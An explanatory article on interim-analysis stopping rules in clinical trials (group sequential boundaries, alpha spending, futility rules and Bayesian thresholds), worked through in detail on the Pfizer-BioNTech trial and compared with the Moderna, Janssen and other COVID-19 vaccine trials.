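| 2 | 40% | 3.23 (0.06%) | 2.41 (1.38%) | 2.49 (1.00%) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 (0.45%) | 2.41 (1.83%) | 2.41 (1.50%) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 (1.28%) | 2.41 (2.19%) | 2.34 (2.00%) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 (2.50%) | 2.41 (2.50%) | 2.28 (2.50%) |

A vaccine trial with a null value of 30% VE might plan for 164 cases and take its first look after 33. Under Pocock's rule, it can stop at that look if no more than six of the 33 cases are in the vaccine arm, which means an estimated VE of at least 78%. Under O'Brien-Fleming, it can stop only if there is at most one, an estimate of about 97%. At the last look, Pocock's rule is the stricter one, requiring an estimate of about 54%, compared with about 51% under O'Brien-Fleming. In an example from Janani and colleagues, a trial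 with three planned looks gets a p-value of 0.018 at the second, so it stops under Pocock's rule but continues under O'Brien-Fleming.

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but requires a larger maximum trial. To keep 90% power with five looks, planners would have to raise the 164 cases to about 198, compared with about 168 under O'Brien-Fleming. If the treatment works, the average trial is still smaller than one with a single test. Massonnaud and colleagues give figures for a trial that would need 500 participants with a single test, a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power. With five looks under Pocock's rule, the maximum is 627 and the average is 394. Ten looks lower the average by only one more participant, and with 20 or more it starts to rise again.

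Planners tend to prefer O'Brien-Fleming when they expect a modest effect and want to keep nearly all their power for the final analysis. For a very effective vaccine, the choice matters less. If the true VE is 95%, the interim analysis at 33 cases has about a 53% chance of success even under O'Brien-Fleming and more than 99% under Pocock.

Richard Peto suggested a simpler rule, which is to require a p-value below 0.001 at each interim analysis and use the usual 5% threshold at the end. With four interim looks, the total error rate is at most 5.4%.

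### Alpha spending

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods assumed a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which are hard to schedule in an epidemic. A committee may plan to meet after 82 cases and find that 98 have come in by the time the data are ready. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by fixing in advance how much of the error rate (alpha) the trial may use up by any point, then calculating the boundaries at each look.

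They use a spending function α\*(*t*), where *t* is the share of the planned data collected so far. It starts at zero and reaches the full error rate α at *t* = 1. Two common choices imitate the older rules:

Pocock type: α\*(*t*) = α ln[1 + (*e* − 1)*t*]

O'Brien-Fleming type: α\*(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(*z* ÷ √*t*)]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and *z* is 2.24 for a one-sided α of 2.5%. At each look, the statistician keeps the earlier boundaries and sets the new one so that the probability of a false success at any look so far equals α\*(*t*).

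With the O'Brien-Fleming type, a look at half the data may use 0.15 percentage points of the 2.5% overall error rate, which gives a boundary of 2.96. If the committee meets at 60% of the data instead, the look may use 0.38 percentage points, and the boundary drops to 2.67. The final boundary then rises from 1.97 to 1.98, which keeps the overall error rate at 2.5%.

The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the observed difference between the arms. The committee can move a meeting because cases came in quickly or because of a holiday, but if it adds a look because the last result fell just short of the boundary, the calculation no longer holds. The planners also have to choose the function before the trial, since a researcher who has seen the data could pick whichever one makes the result significant.

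### Binding and non-binding futility rules

Many trials also have a futility boundary, which lets them stop when success has become unlikely. Like Pfizer's phase 2 review, this extra chance to stop can only lower the type I error rate. The rule is binding or non-binding depending on how planners treat this reduction.

Suppose a trial has one interim look, halfway through, at which it can stop only for futility, and it does so if the z-score is below 1. Otherwise it continues to a final test with a z-score threshold of 1.96. Some useless treatments that would have passed the final test by chance are now stopped halfway, so the type I error rate falls from 2.5% to about 2.0%. Power also falls, from 90% to about 85%, because some useful treatments have poor early results and are stopped too.

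With a non-binding futility rule, the planners leave the final boundary at 1.96, and the error rate is at most 2.5% whether or not the committee follows the rule. With a binding rule, they use the spare half a percentage point to lower the final boundary to about 1.85, which recovers some of the lost power. The committee then has to stop whenever the rule's condition is met. If it continues anyway, perhaps to collect more safety data, the error rate rises to about 3.2%.

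A non-binding rule is therefore safer when people may have good reasons to override it. Neither binding nor non-binding futility rules can replace proper success boundaries. When Massonnaud and colleagues added futility rules to trials that tested for success at an uncorrected 5% level at every look, the false positive rate fell but usually stayed well above 5%.

### Does a Bayesian trial need a penalty?

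In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a prior distribution for the treatment effect and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. They might declare success when the posterior probability that the treatment works exceeds 95%. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this threshold has to be stricter when researchers look at the data more than once.

The argument against correcting for repeated looks starts from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a vaccine trial has 10 cases in the vaccine arm and 40 in the placebo arm. The posterior is the same whether the researchers had always planned to stop at 50 cases or stopped because the result looked good. The decision to stop depended on data that are already in the calculation, so it adds no term that involves the true vaccine efficacy, and it cancels out. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advises the FDA, concludes in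 *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that even an infinite number of looks needs no adjustment.

Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, propose replacing the type I error rate with the probability that a claim of success is false. If a trial stops only when the posterior probability of "no benefit" is below 5%, then fewer than 5% of such claims should be false, however many looks there were. On this view, regulators care about the probability that a claim is false, while the type I error rate is the probability of claiming success if the drug were useless.

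An old objection is that a researcher could keep sampling until the posterior probability reached 95%. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) describes the statistician Donald Berry's reply that the posterior probability has no tendency to drift upward. If it is 94% now, its expected value after the next patient is also 94%. This is correct on average over the treatment effects in the prior, but not for a treatment whose effect is exactly zero, which is the case that worries those who raise the objection.

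With a very flat prior, the posterior probability of benefit is one minus the one-sided p-value, so the Bayesian rule is equivalent to the uncorrected test. Zhou and Ji calculated how often a treatment with no effect would be declared successful, using a 95% threshold and a fairly flat prior: 5% of the time with one look, 13% with five and 39% with 1,000. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in simulations of two large intensive-care trials, run 10,000 times under each scenario. The group sequential rules controlled the type I error rate well, but the Bayesian rules did not, even though they required a posterior probability of 99% to stop for efficacy.

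Massonnaud and colleagues also measured how often a claim of success is false, an error measure suited to Bayesian analysis. They simulated trials with up to 500 observations and between one and 500 looks, declaring success when the posterior probability of benefit exceeded 95%. They analysed the data using an investigator's prior and drew the true effects from a reviewer's prior, both centred on zero. A wide prior means that large effects, good or bad, are common, and a narrow one means that most treatments do very little.

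The table converts some of their results into the share of success claims that are false. Each width is the prior's standard deviation, in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

| Investigator's prior | Reviewer's prior | 1 look | 5 looks | 100 looks | 500 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 5% | 11% | 19% | 20% |
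| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 12% | 26% | 31% |

When the priors match, no more than 5% of the claims are false even after 500 looks, as Arjas and Gasbarra would predict. But a claim of success still becomes less convincing with more looks, because the share of false claims rises, in the first row from about one in 330 to one in 23. When the reviewer thinks large effects are rarer than the investigator does, the share of false claims exceeds 5%, and the excess grows with the number of looks.

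Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that repeated looks affect Bayesian trials no less than others, which is slightly too strong, because their own simulations show the 5% limit holding when the prior is right. More usefully, they point out that nobody can guarantee the prior is right. An investigator can choose a very wide prior in the name of neutrality, even though it implies that enormous effects are common. The null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is the most sceptical prior possible, so people with different priors can all accept the type I error rate as an upper limit on the risk of a false positive. I think that is a good reason for a regulator to keep using the type I error rate when judging a company that has picked its own prior.

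 The argument has less force inside a company that is deciding how to spend its own money.

Frequentist and Bayesian designs can use the same stopping boundaries. Stallard and colleagues show that Pocock's five-look rule is identical to a Bayesian rule with a flat prior and a threshold of 99.2% at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming rule nearly matches a Bayesian rule with a threshold of only 61% and a very pessimistic prior that carries twice the weight of all the data in the trial. Stallard and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone with that opinion would run the trial. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial combined the two approaches by defining success in terms of posterior probability and setting thresholds that held the overall type I error rate to 2.5%.

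### FDA's 2026 draft guidance

Before 2026, regulators often recommended that companies calibrate Bayesian designs to the usual error rates (Lee, 2024, *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*). On 12 January 2026, the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which covers trials whose main conclusion depends on a Bayesian analysis.

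A company can define success as a high enough posterior probability that the effect exceeds a stated size. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the company can choose the probability threshold and effect size to control the type I error rate. If FDA agrees that this is unnecessary, the company can instead choose them using Bayesian measures, such as the probability of a correct decision averaged over a prior. Such agreements come up mostly for children's medicines and rare diseases, according to *FDA's Bayesian Guidance*, an analysis by the trial-software company Cytel. Controlling the type I error rate can still be appropriate when an adaptive design uses Bayesian methods within a conventional framework.

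Either way, FDA wants the company to specify and justify its prior before the trial, work out how the design performs in a range of plausible scenarios, supply its simulation code, and show how much the conclusion changes under other priors. Reviewers can rerun the analysis with a more sceptical prior, which partly solves the problem of whose prior to use.

The draft also covers priors built from earlier trials. FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeat *C. difficile* infections, whose phase 3 analysis formally included phase 2 data. This also pools phases, so it carries the same risk that lucky early results will bias the analysis. Companies can reduce that risk by giving the earlier data less weight.

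### Why trials that stop early overestimate the effect

Trials that stop early overestimate the effect for much the same reason that the estimate for the best-looking of the four vaccines was too high. A trial stops early only if its estimate is high enough to cross the boundary, and some estimates are that high partly by chance.

Suppose a vaccine has a true VE of 60% and its trial uses Pocock's five-look rule. The trial can stop at the first look, after 33 cases, only if the estimated VE is at least 78%. About 13% of such trials will reach this threshold by chance, and those trials will overestimate the VE by at least 18 percentage points.

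With only two looks, at 82 and 164 cases, Pocock's boundary is 2.18. By the normal approximation, about 54% of trials stop halfway, with a typical estimate of 67%. The rest continue, and their typical final estimate is about 56% because they had an unlucky first half. With a stricter boundary, fewer trials stop early, but their estimates are more exaggerated. Under O'Brien-Fleming, about 31% of trials would stop halfway, with a typical estimate of 70%.

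The bias is small when the true effect is far above the boundary. In the two-look trial, the halfway estimate only has to reach about 59% to stop the trial under Pocock's rule. A vaccine with a true VE of 95% will almost never fall below that, so nearly every trial stops halfway, whether chance raised or lowered its estimate, and the estimates average close to the true value. The bias is also small when a trial stops late, because it already has most of its planned data and the rest would change the estimate little.

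Statisticians can correct for the bias by calculating how much a trial with the same stopping rule would overestimate each possible true effect, then finding the true effect that best fits the observed estimate. A reviewer combining many trials may not need this correction. If she includes all trials of the 60% effective vaccine, whether or not they stopped early, and weights each by its number of cases, the overestimates and underestimates cancel and she gets 60%. If she excludes early-stopped trials as unreliable, she gets 56%.

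## How did the Pfizer-BioNTech interim analysis plan work?

Pfizer's statisticians planned to analyze the trial data up to five times, after 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 cases. Each time, they would calculate the posterior probability that vaccine efficacy was above 30%. They would declare success if that probability exceeded 99.5% at an interim analysis or 98.6% at the final one. An appendix to the *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* sets out the model, which is simple enough to reproduce in a spreadsheet.

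### A binomial model of the cases

The number of people who fall ill in each arm depends on the vaccine, the length of follow-up and how much virus is going around. Pfizer's statisticians assumed that each arm's count followed a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, fairly rare events occur. The expected count is *T*₁λ₁ in the vaccine arm and *T*₀λ₀ in the placebo arm, where *T* is the arm's total follow-up time and λ is its illness rate.

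They then took the total number of cases as given and looked only at how it split between the arms. If both counts are Poisson, the number of cases in the vaccine arm follows a binomial distribution. Each new case is like the toss of a biased coin, which puts the case in the vaccine arm with probability

θ = *T*₁λ₁ ÷ (*T*₁λ₁ + *T*₀λ₀)

Because λ₁ equals (1 − VE) × λ₀, the placebo illness rate cancels out. With equal follow-up, what remains is the formula given earlier:

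θ = (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

At the null value of 30% VE, θ is 7/17. A surge in the epidemic makes cases arrive faster but does not change θ, so the test's validity did not depend on predicting the course of the pandemic.

By the final analysis, the vaccine arm had 2,214 person-years of follow-up and the placebo arm had 2,222. The statisticians adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment only moves the null value of θ from 0.4118 to 0.4109, which is too little to matter here.

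The coin-toss model assumes that cases are independent. If one participant infected another in the same household, the model would count two tosses where there was arguably only one. No participant could contribute two cases, because only their first illness counted.

### How pessimistic was the prior?

The statisticians gave θ a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior. A beta prior is convenient for this model because its two parameters act like counts of earlier cases. This one acts as if the trial had already seen 0.7 of a case in the vaccine arm and one in the placebo arm, so it has the same weight as 1.7 cases.

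The statistician Stephen Senn (2021) called the trial a magnificent achievement but wrote that he had come to a "rather cynical conclusion" about how Pfizer arrived at those values. Simple arithmetic produces them if the second parameter is fixed at 1 and the first is chosen so that the mean of θ matches a VE of 30%. The exact mean is 7/17, which would give a first parameter of 0.7. Rounding 7/17 to 0.4118 first gives 0.4118 ÷ 0.5882, which is 0.700102. The six digits are therefore probably a by-product of rounding.

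The plan describes a prior centred on 30% as one that "can be considered pessimistic". That is fair if the comparison is with the 60% that the statisticians assumed when they chose the size of the trial. But the prior isn't sceptical about whether the vaccine would beat the null value. Because the second parameter is 1, the probability that θ lies below any value *x* is just *x* raised to the power 0.700102. The probability that VE exceeds 30% is therefore

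(7/17)^0.700102 ≈ 0.54

Before the first case, the prior gave success slightly better than even odds. It gave a 42% probability to a VE above 60% and a 19% probability to a VE above 90%. The median VE was about 41%, which differs from the 30% VE corresponding to the mean of θ because the distribution is lopsided.

The prior is better described as "vague" than "pessimistic". It gave a 38% probability that the vaccine made people more likely to get COVID-19, and its central 95% range for VE ran from −2,620% to 99.5%. At a VE of −2,620%, vaccinated people would get COVID-19 about 27 times as often as unvaccinated people.

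The label made no practical difference, because the prior carried only as much weight as 1.7 cases, compared with 32 real ones. A uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely, would have given the same five success boundaries.

### From posterior probability to a count of cases

Updating the prior takes one addition for each arm. With *v* cases in the vaccine arm and *p* in the placebo arm, the posterior distribution of θ is

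Beta(0.700102 + *v*, 1 + *p*)

The posterior probability that VE exceeds 30% is the share of this distribution below 7/17. If six of the first 32 cases are in the vaccine arm, the posterior is Beta(6.7, 27), and about 99.6% of it lies below 7/17, so the vaccine passes. With seven cases in the vaccine arm, the share is 98.9%, so it doesn't pass. The vaccine therefore passes this interim analysis if six or fewer of the 32 cases are in the vaccine arm.

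The statisticians did the same for the other looks. Each split in the table gives vaccine cases first, then placebo cases, with the estimated VE in brackets.

| Look | Total cases | Success if no worse than | Futility if no better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6:26 (76.9%) | 15:17 (11.8%) |
| 2 | 62 | 15:47 (68.1%) | 26:36 (27.8%) |
| 3 | 92 | 25:67 (62.7%) | 35:57 (38.6%) |
| 4 | 120 | 35:85 (58.8%) | none |
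| Final | 164 | 53:111 (52.3%) | none |

Once the rule is expressed as case counts, applying it doesn't require the Bayesian calculation that produced it. A statistician who distrusts priors could use the same counts and calculate their error rate with standard frequentist methods.

Any result that met these criteria would also have met both parts of FDA's standard. The lowest passing estimate was 52.3%, just above the agency's 50% minimum. A 98.6% posterior probability that VE is above 30% leaves only a 1.4% probability that it is lower. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% below its lower end, so that end would also be above 30%.

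With a prior this weak, a posterior probability of 99.5% corresponds to a z-score of about 2.58, and 98.6% to about 2.20. Pfizer's threshold therefore changed fairly little between analyses. It was much closer to Pocock's constant 2.41 than to the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which falls from 4.56 to 2.04 over five looks. A single test at 164 cases with a 2.5% error rate would have allowed 54 cases in the vaccine arm. Adding four earlier chances to succeed lowered that limit by one case at the final analysis and caused a small loss of power.

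### When would the trial give up?

The futility rule used a different calculation. At each of the first three looks, the statisticians would calculate the probability that the trial would succeed if it ran to 164 cases. If that probability was below 5%, the trial could stop.

They did not know θ, so they averaged the probability of success over its posterior distribution. This average, called the predictive probability of success, accounts for both chance in the remaining cases and uncertainty about the vaccine's efficacy.

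If 15 of the first 32 cases are in the vaccine arm, that arm can have at most 38 of the next 132 cases, or 29%, to finish with no more than 53. Its share so far is 47%, and the predictive probability of staying within the limit is about 3%, so the trial is futile. If the vaccine arm had 14 of the first 32 cases, the probability would be about 7% and the trial would continue.

The futility rule becomes more demanding as fewer cases remain. At 92 cases, the trial could stop for futility even with an estimated VE of 38.6%, which is above the null value. At that estimate, 35 of the first 92 cases would be in the vaccine arm, and the trial could succeed only if that share dropped sharply, to at most 18 of the last 72. The statisticians set no futility boundary at 120 cases, when stopping would save little.

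### How often would the plan get it wrong?

For the first look, the probability of success is the binomial probability of six or fewer vaccine cases out of 32. If the true VE is 80%, θ is 1/6 and that probability is 72%. For each later look, the calculation has to keep track of the trials that haven't yet stopped. The probability of still running with *k* vaccine cases at 62 is

Σ P(*j* of the first 32) × P(*k* − *j* of the next 30)

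where *j* runs from 7 to 14, the results at which the first look leads to no decision. Repeating this step gives the probability of every outcome without any simulation.

The table shows the plan's reported probability of success at each look. The last column is the sum of the plan's separate futility probabilities.

| True VE | 32 cases | 62 | 92 | 120 | 164 | Success overall | Futility stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
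| 30% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 43.9% | 23.7% |
| 60% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 86.6% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 3.6% | >99.9% | about 0.4% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 3.7% | 0.3% | <0.1% | >99.9% | <0.3% |

(The overall figure for a VE of 70% looks like a slip. The five probabilities in that row add up to 99.4%.)

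The first row gives the type I error rate, 2.1%. (A vaccine that did nothing would have passed about 3 times in 10,000.) The 2.1% rate is below the permitted 2.5% partly because cases come in whole numbers, so the statisticians couldn't adjust the boundaries finely enough to reach exactly 2.5%.

At a VE of 60%, the trial would succeed 86.6% of the time, slightly less than the 90% power the statisticians quoted to justify 164 cases. The 90% figure matches a single test at the end, without interim looks or futility stops. They reduce the power but would usually let the trial finish sooner, after an average of about 103 cases at a VE of 60% and about 42 at 80%.

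Pfizer planned the trial for a vaccine with a VE above 50%. A vaccine with a VE of 50% would have had a much lower chance of success, at 44%, and a 24% chance of an early stop for futility. FDA asked for an estimate of at least 50%, so a vaccine whose true VE was exactly 50% would have failed about half the time even in a very large trial.

### Does the error rate depend on obeying the futility rule?

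The plan made the futility boundaries non-binding, so Pfizer could have continued the trial after crossing one. But the plan's futility probabilities suggest that the 2.1% assumes a trial always stops at a crossed boundary. If the true VE is 30% and every trial continues to 62 cases, about half will have 26 or more of those cases in the vaccine arm. The plan gives only a 23.1% probability of stopping for futility at that look, which makes sense if the figure excludes trials that had already stopped at 32 cases.

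If Pfizer ignored the futility rule, a few of the trials it would have stopped could recover and produce a false success. At a VE of 30%, a trial with 15 vaccine cases out of 32 has about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing with 53 or fewer, and trials that were further behind have a smaller chance. Across all three futility looks, this adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false success, for a total of about 2.2%.

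That is still below 2.5%, so the design controlled the type I error rate whether or not Pfizer followed the futility rule.

The success boundaries were non-binding too. Pfizer could declare efficacy at an interim look and keep following participants, which it did.

### The results in November 2020

Pfizer didn't carry out the 32-case look, and by its first interim analysis the trial had passed both 62 and 92 cases. Pfizer's *Summary of Clinical Efficacy* (2021) reports 94 cases as of 4 November 2020 among people with no sign of earlier infection, with 4 in the vaccine arm and 90 in the placebo arm. The estimated vaccine efficacy was 95.5%, and the posterior probability that it exceeded 30% was above 99.99%.

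The plan lists no limit for 94 cases, but by its formula success required 26 or fewer of them to be in the vaccine arm. The other rules described earlier would have set similar limits.

| Rule, applied at 94 cases | Most vaccine cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Pfizer's 99.5% posterior probability | 26 |
| Pocock, five looks | 26 |
| Wald's likelihood ratio of 36 | 26 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 25 |
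| Peto's p-value of 0.001 | 22 |
| Actual result | 4 |

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test was about 9 million, against a threshold of 36. If the true VE had been 30%, a split of 4 to 90 or better would have occurred in fewer than one in a thousand trillion trials. Any boundary from the statistical literature would have led to the same conclusion.

The vaccine would also have passed if Pfizer had set the null value at a VE of nearly 86% instead of 30%. Given the interim data, the posterior probability that VE exceeded 86.0% was 99.5%.

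The final analysis used data up to 14 November and included 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine arm and 162 in the placebo arm. With that many cases, the limit for the vaccine arm would have been roughly 55. The estimated VE was 95.0%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% posterior probability) from 90.3% to 97.6%. Subtracting the interim counts leaves 4 vaccine cases and 72 placebo cases in the last ten days, which gives a VE of about 94%. There is no sign that chance had inflated the interim estimate, and there was little reason to expect this for a vaccine so far above the boundary.

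The last ten days of data added 76 cases, nearly as many as the trial had collected before then. The statisticians had assumed an illness rate of 1.3% a year in the placebo arm, but the rate in the final data was about 7.3%. As a result, the interim analysis gave an efficacy result with only ten fewer days of data than the final analysis. The rest of the trial's speed came from its size and the state of the epidemic.

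### Did other choices in the analysis matter?

A boundary protects against chance results, but not against mistakes in which participants the researchers excluded or which cases they counted, so those choices are worth checking too.

The main analysis excluded 311 people in the vaccine arm and 60 in the placebo arm for important deviations from the protocol. An imbalance like that could hide vaccine failures. Most of it came from errors in handling or giving the injection, such as wrong doses or the use of material that the distributor had judged unsuitable. These errors are more likely with a vaccine that needs careful preparation than with salt water. Pfizer also analysed everyone who had received both doses, regardless of deviations. This added three cases to the placebo arm and none to the vaccine arm, and the efficacy estimate became 95.2%.

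A stricter analysis counts every case from the first injection onward, including those that began before the vaccine had time to work. This gives 50 cases in the vaccine arm and 275 in the placebo arm, for an estimated VE of 82%. This estimate is much lower, but 39 of the 50 vaccine-arm cases occurred before the second dose. Its 95% interval, from 75.6% to 86.9%, is also far above 30%.

The plan had a second primary endpoint, which included people with signs of earlier infection. Testing two endpoints at 2.5% each would normally raise the chance of at least one false success. To avoid this, the statisticians tested the second endpoint only if the first had succeeded, and could then test six secondary endpoints in order in the same way. If the vaccine has no real effect on the first endpoint, any false success has to start there, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If it does have an effect,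 success there isn't an error, and the next endpoint can be tested at the full 2.5%. The second endpoint had 9 cases in the vaccine group and 169 in the placebo group, a VE of 94.6%.

### How should Pfizer have reported a Bayesian result?

Ji and Yuan (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis for the BNT162b2 COVID-19*, accepted that the vaccine worked but criticised how the trial's main publication, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presented the evidence. The article's text called the range from 90.3% to 97.6% a confidence interval, although a table correctly labelled it a credible interval.

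A 95% credible interval contains the true VE with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true VE in about 95% of repeated trials, but it does not give the probability that the interval from this particular trial does. The mistake had almost no numerical effect here. Pfizer's efficacy summary also reports a conventional confidence interval of 90.0% to 97.9% for the same 170 cases.

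Ji and Yuan's other main complaint was that the article reported posterior probabilities only in its discussion section. Doctors want to know how likely it is that the vaccine works well, which they can learn from a posterior probability but not from a p-value. Ji and Yuan suggest reporting this probability for several levels of efficacy. The probability that VE exceeded 30% was above 99.99%, but that is not very informative for a vaccine this good. It would have been more useful to publish the probability that VE exceeded 90%, which was about 98%.

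They also objected that neither the protocol nor the article described the model clearly, so they had to reconstruct it to reproduce the published intervals. Their supplement gives the total number of cases as 162, but that is the placebo count, and the total was 170. Pfizer's analysis plan does contain the full model, so the complaint is about what readers of the article could see, not whether the statisticians had fixed the model in advance.

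Ji and Yuan's last point is more debatable. They prefer a model that gives each arm its own probability of illness, because investigators enrolled people and then watched for cases instead of sampling from a fixed pool of cases. This model can estimate the illness rate in each arm, but it ignores differences in follow-up time. It was also reasonable for Pfizer to take the number of cases as given, because that number triggered the analyses. Ji and Yuan's model produces an interval from 90.8% to 97.9%. Most of the small shift from Pfizer's interval comes from the prior, since Pfizer's adds 0.7 of a case to the 8 in the vaccine arm and their formula adds none.

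### What if the statisticians had not tuned the thresholds?

He and Yu (2026), in *adabay*, estimated how the Pfizer-BioNTech trial would have performed with a 99% threshold at every look instead of thresholds of 99.5% and 98.6%. The trial was one of four examples for a software package that evaluates Bayesian group sequential designs. In a million simulated trials per scenario, the re-design with five looks had a type I error rate of 2.90% and power of 87.7%.

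This is not an error rate for Pfizer's trial, because He and Yu chose conventional thresholds to demonstrate the software and did not try to tune them to 2.5%. Their setup differs from the real plan in several other ways.

| | Pfizer's plan | He and Yu's re-design |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of looks | Fixed numbers of cases | Fixed amounts of follow-up time |
| Prior | One, on the split of cases | One for the illness rate in each arm |
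| Success threshold | 99.5% at interim looks, 98.6% at the end | 99% at every look |
| Futility | Less than 5% chance of eventual success | More than 90% probability that VE is below 30% |
| Is futility binding? | No | Yes |
| Type I error rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Power at 60% VE | 86.6% | 87.7% |

The timing is the deepest difference. He and Yu placed the looks where 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 cases would be expected if the VE were 60% and the placebo illness rate 1.8% a year. The first look, for instance, comes after about 1,270 person-years in each arm. The number of cases at that point is random, and a weaker vaccine or a worse epidemic would produce more of them. In Pfizer's plan the number of cases was fixed and the date was random. (He and Yu also write that the trial crossed its boundary at the fourth interim analysis. Pfizer's efficacy summary shows that it did so at the first one carried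 out.)

The flat threshold is probably the main reason for the higher error rate. Stallard and colleagues showed that Pocock's five-look rule is equivalent to a threshold of 99.2% with a flat prior, so 99% at all five looks is slightly too lenient. If anything, the binding futility rule makes the 2.90% too low. He and Yu note that the rate is typically a few tenths of a percentage point higher if the rule is ignored.

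Another of He and Yu's examples suggests why Pfizer used a stricter threshold for the interim looks than for the final one. In a re-design of a septic shock trial, also with five looks, no single threshold gave 90% power while keeping the type I error rate at 2.5% or less; the highest power was 86%. With thresholds of 99.7% at the four interim looks and 98.0% at the final look, the power was 90.2% and the error rate was 2.4%. The comparison slightly favours the two-threshold design, because He and Yu treated futility as binding only in that design.

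## How did the other COVID-19 vaccine trials decide when to report?

Moderna, Janssen, Novavax, AstraZeneca and CureVac all used the same null value as Pfizer, a VE of 30%, and planned to analyse their data after set numbers of cases. They differed in how often they would look, how strict they would be at the early looks and which illnesses they counted, though all required a positive virus test.

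| Trial | Null value | Boundary | Planned looks (cases) | Result needed | What counted as a case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 30% | O'Brien-Fleming type | 53, 106, 151 | VE of 74.1%, 56.5%, 49.5% | One respiratory or two other symptoms, from 14 days after dose 2 | 95 cases: 94.5%; 196 cases: 94.1% |
| Janssen | 30% | Wald's test with a maximum | At least weekly, from 42 to 154 | VE of about 76% at 42 cases, 53% at 154 | Moderate or severe illness, from 14 and from 28 days after the only dose | 468 cases: about 66% |
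| Novavax | 30% | Group sequential | 72, 144 | Lower limit above 30% | Symptomatic illness, from 7 days after dose 2 | 77 cases: 90% |
| AstraZeneca (US-led trial) | 30% | O'Brien-Fleming type | 75, 150 | Lower limit above 30% | Symptomatic illness, from about two weeks after dose 2 | 190 cases: 76% |
| CureVac | 30% | Group sequential | 56, 111, 185 | Lower limit above 30% | Symptomatic illness, from about two weeks after dose 2 | 134 cases: 47%; 228 cases: 48% |

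### Moderna

Moderna's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021) gives the boundaries in the next table. The limits on the number of cases in the vaccine arm follow from these boundaries if both arms have equal follow-up.

| Cases | One-sided p-value below | Estimated VE at least | Most vaccine cases allowed | Chance of success by this look if VE is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.0002 | 74.1% | 10 | 4.6% |
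| 106 | 0.0073 | 56.5% | 32 | 61.5% |
| 151 | 0.0227 | 49.5% | 50 | 90.0% |

A moderately good vaccine had almost no chance of passing at the first interim analysis. With Pfizer's flatter boundary, the same vaccine had a 15% chance of passing after only 32 cases. The final boundary, a VE of 49.5%, is slightly below the FDA's 50% minimum. But cases come in whole numbers, and the worst split that passes, 50 vaccine cases to 101 placebo cases, gives a VE of 50.5%.

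Moderna expected to reach 53 cases about five months after the first injection and 151 after ten. By 7 November 2020, just over three months after the trial opened, there were already 95. The first interim analysis therefore took place at 63% of the planned total instead of 35%. The spending function gave a new p-value threshold of 0.0047 for that point, which allowed up to about 27 of the 95 cases to be in the vaccine arm. Five were in the vaccine arm and 90 were in the placebo arm.

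The monitoring board reviewed the result on 15 November and passed it to the trial's oversight group, and it became public the next day, according to *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). But the median follow-up was only seven weeks, short of the two months the FDA asked for. Moderna ran a second analysis on data up to 21 November, when the trial had 196 cases, 11 in the vaccine arm and 185 in the placebo arm. The number of cases had doubled during the two-week wait for safety data. The additional cases split 6 to 95, a VE of about 94%, so there was again no sign that a lucky early result had inflated the estimate.

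If the trial failed to show that VE was above 30%, Moderna also planned to test whether it was above 20%, then 10%, then zero, and stop at the first success. This would have let Moderna report a weaker result without claiming to have met the original target. The extra tests need no correction for multiple testing. If the true VE is 15%, for example, the only false claims are that it exceeds 20% or 30%. Any data strong enough to support the 30% claim would also support the 20% claim, so the chance of making either false claim is the chance of wrongly claiming that VE exceeds 20%, which is at most 2.5%.

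### Janssen's weekly checks

Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, tested a single-dose vaccine. It used Wald's test with the same hypotheses (a VE of 60% against 30%) and threshold (a likelihood ratio of 36) as the earlier worked example. Janssen's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021) converts this into a limit on vaccine cases for every total from 20 to 154 cases. The vaccine would pass with no more than 8 vaccine cases out of 42, 15 out of 62 or 28 out of 100.

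Janssen ended the test at 154 cases at the latest. This left some of the permitted error rate unused, so the statisticians used it at the last case. As a result, the plan allowed 49 of the 154 cases to be in the vaccine group, instead of the 47 that the likelihood ratio alone would allow.

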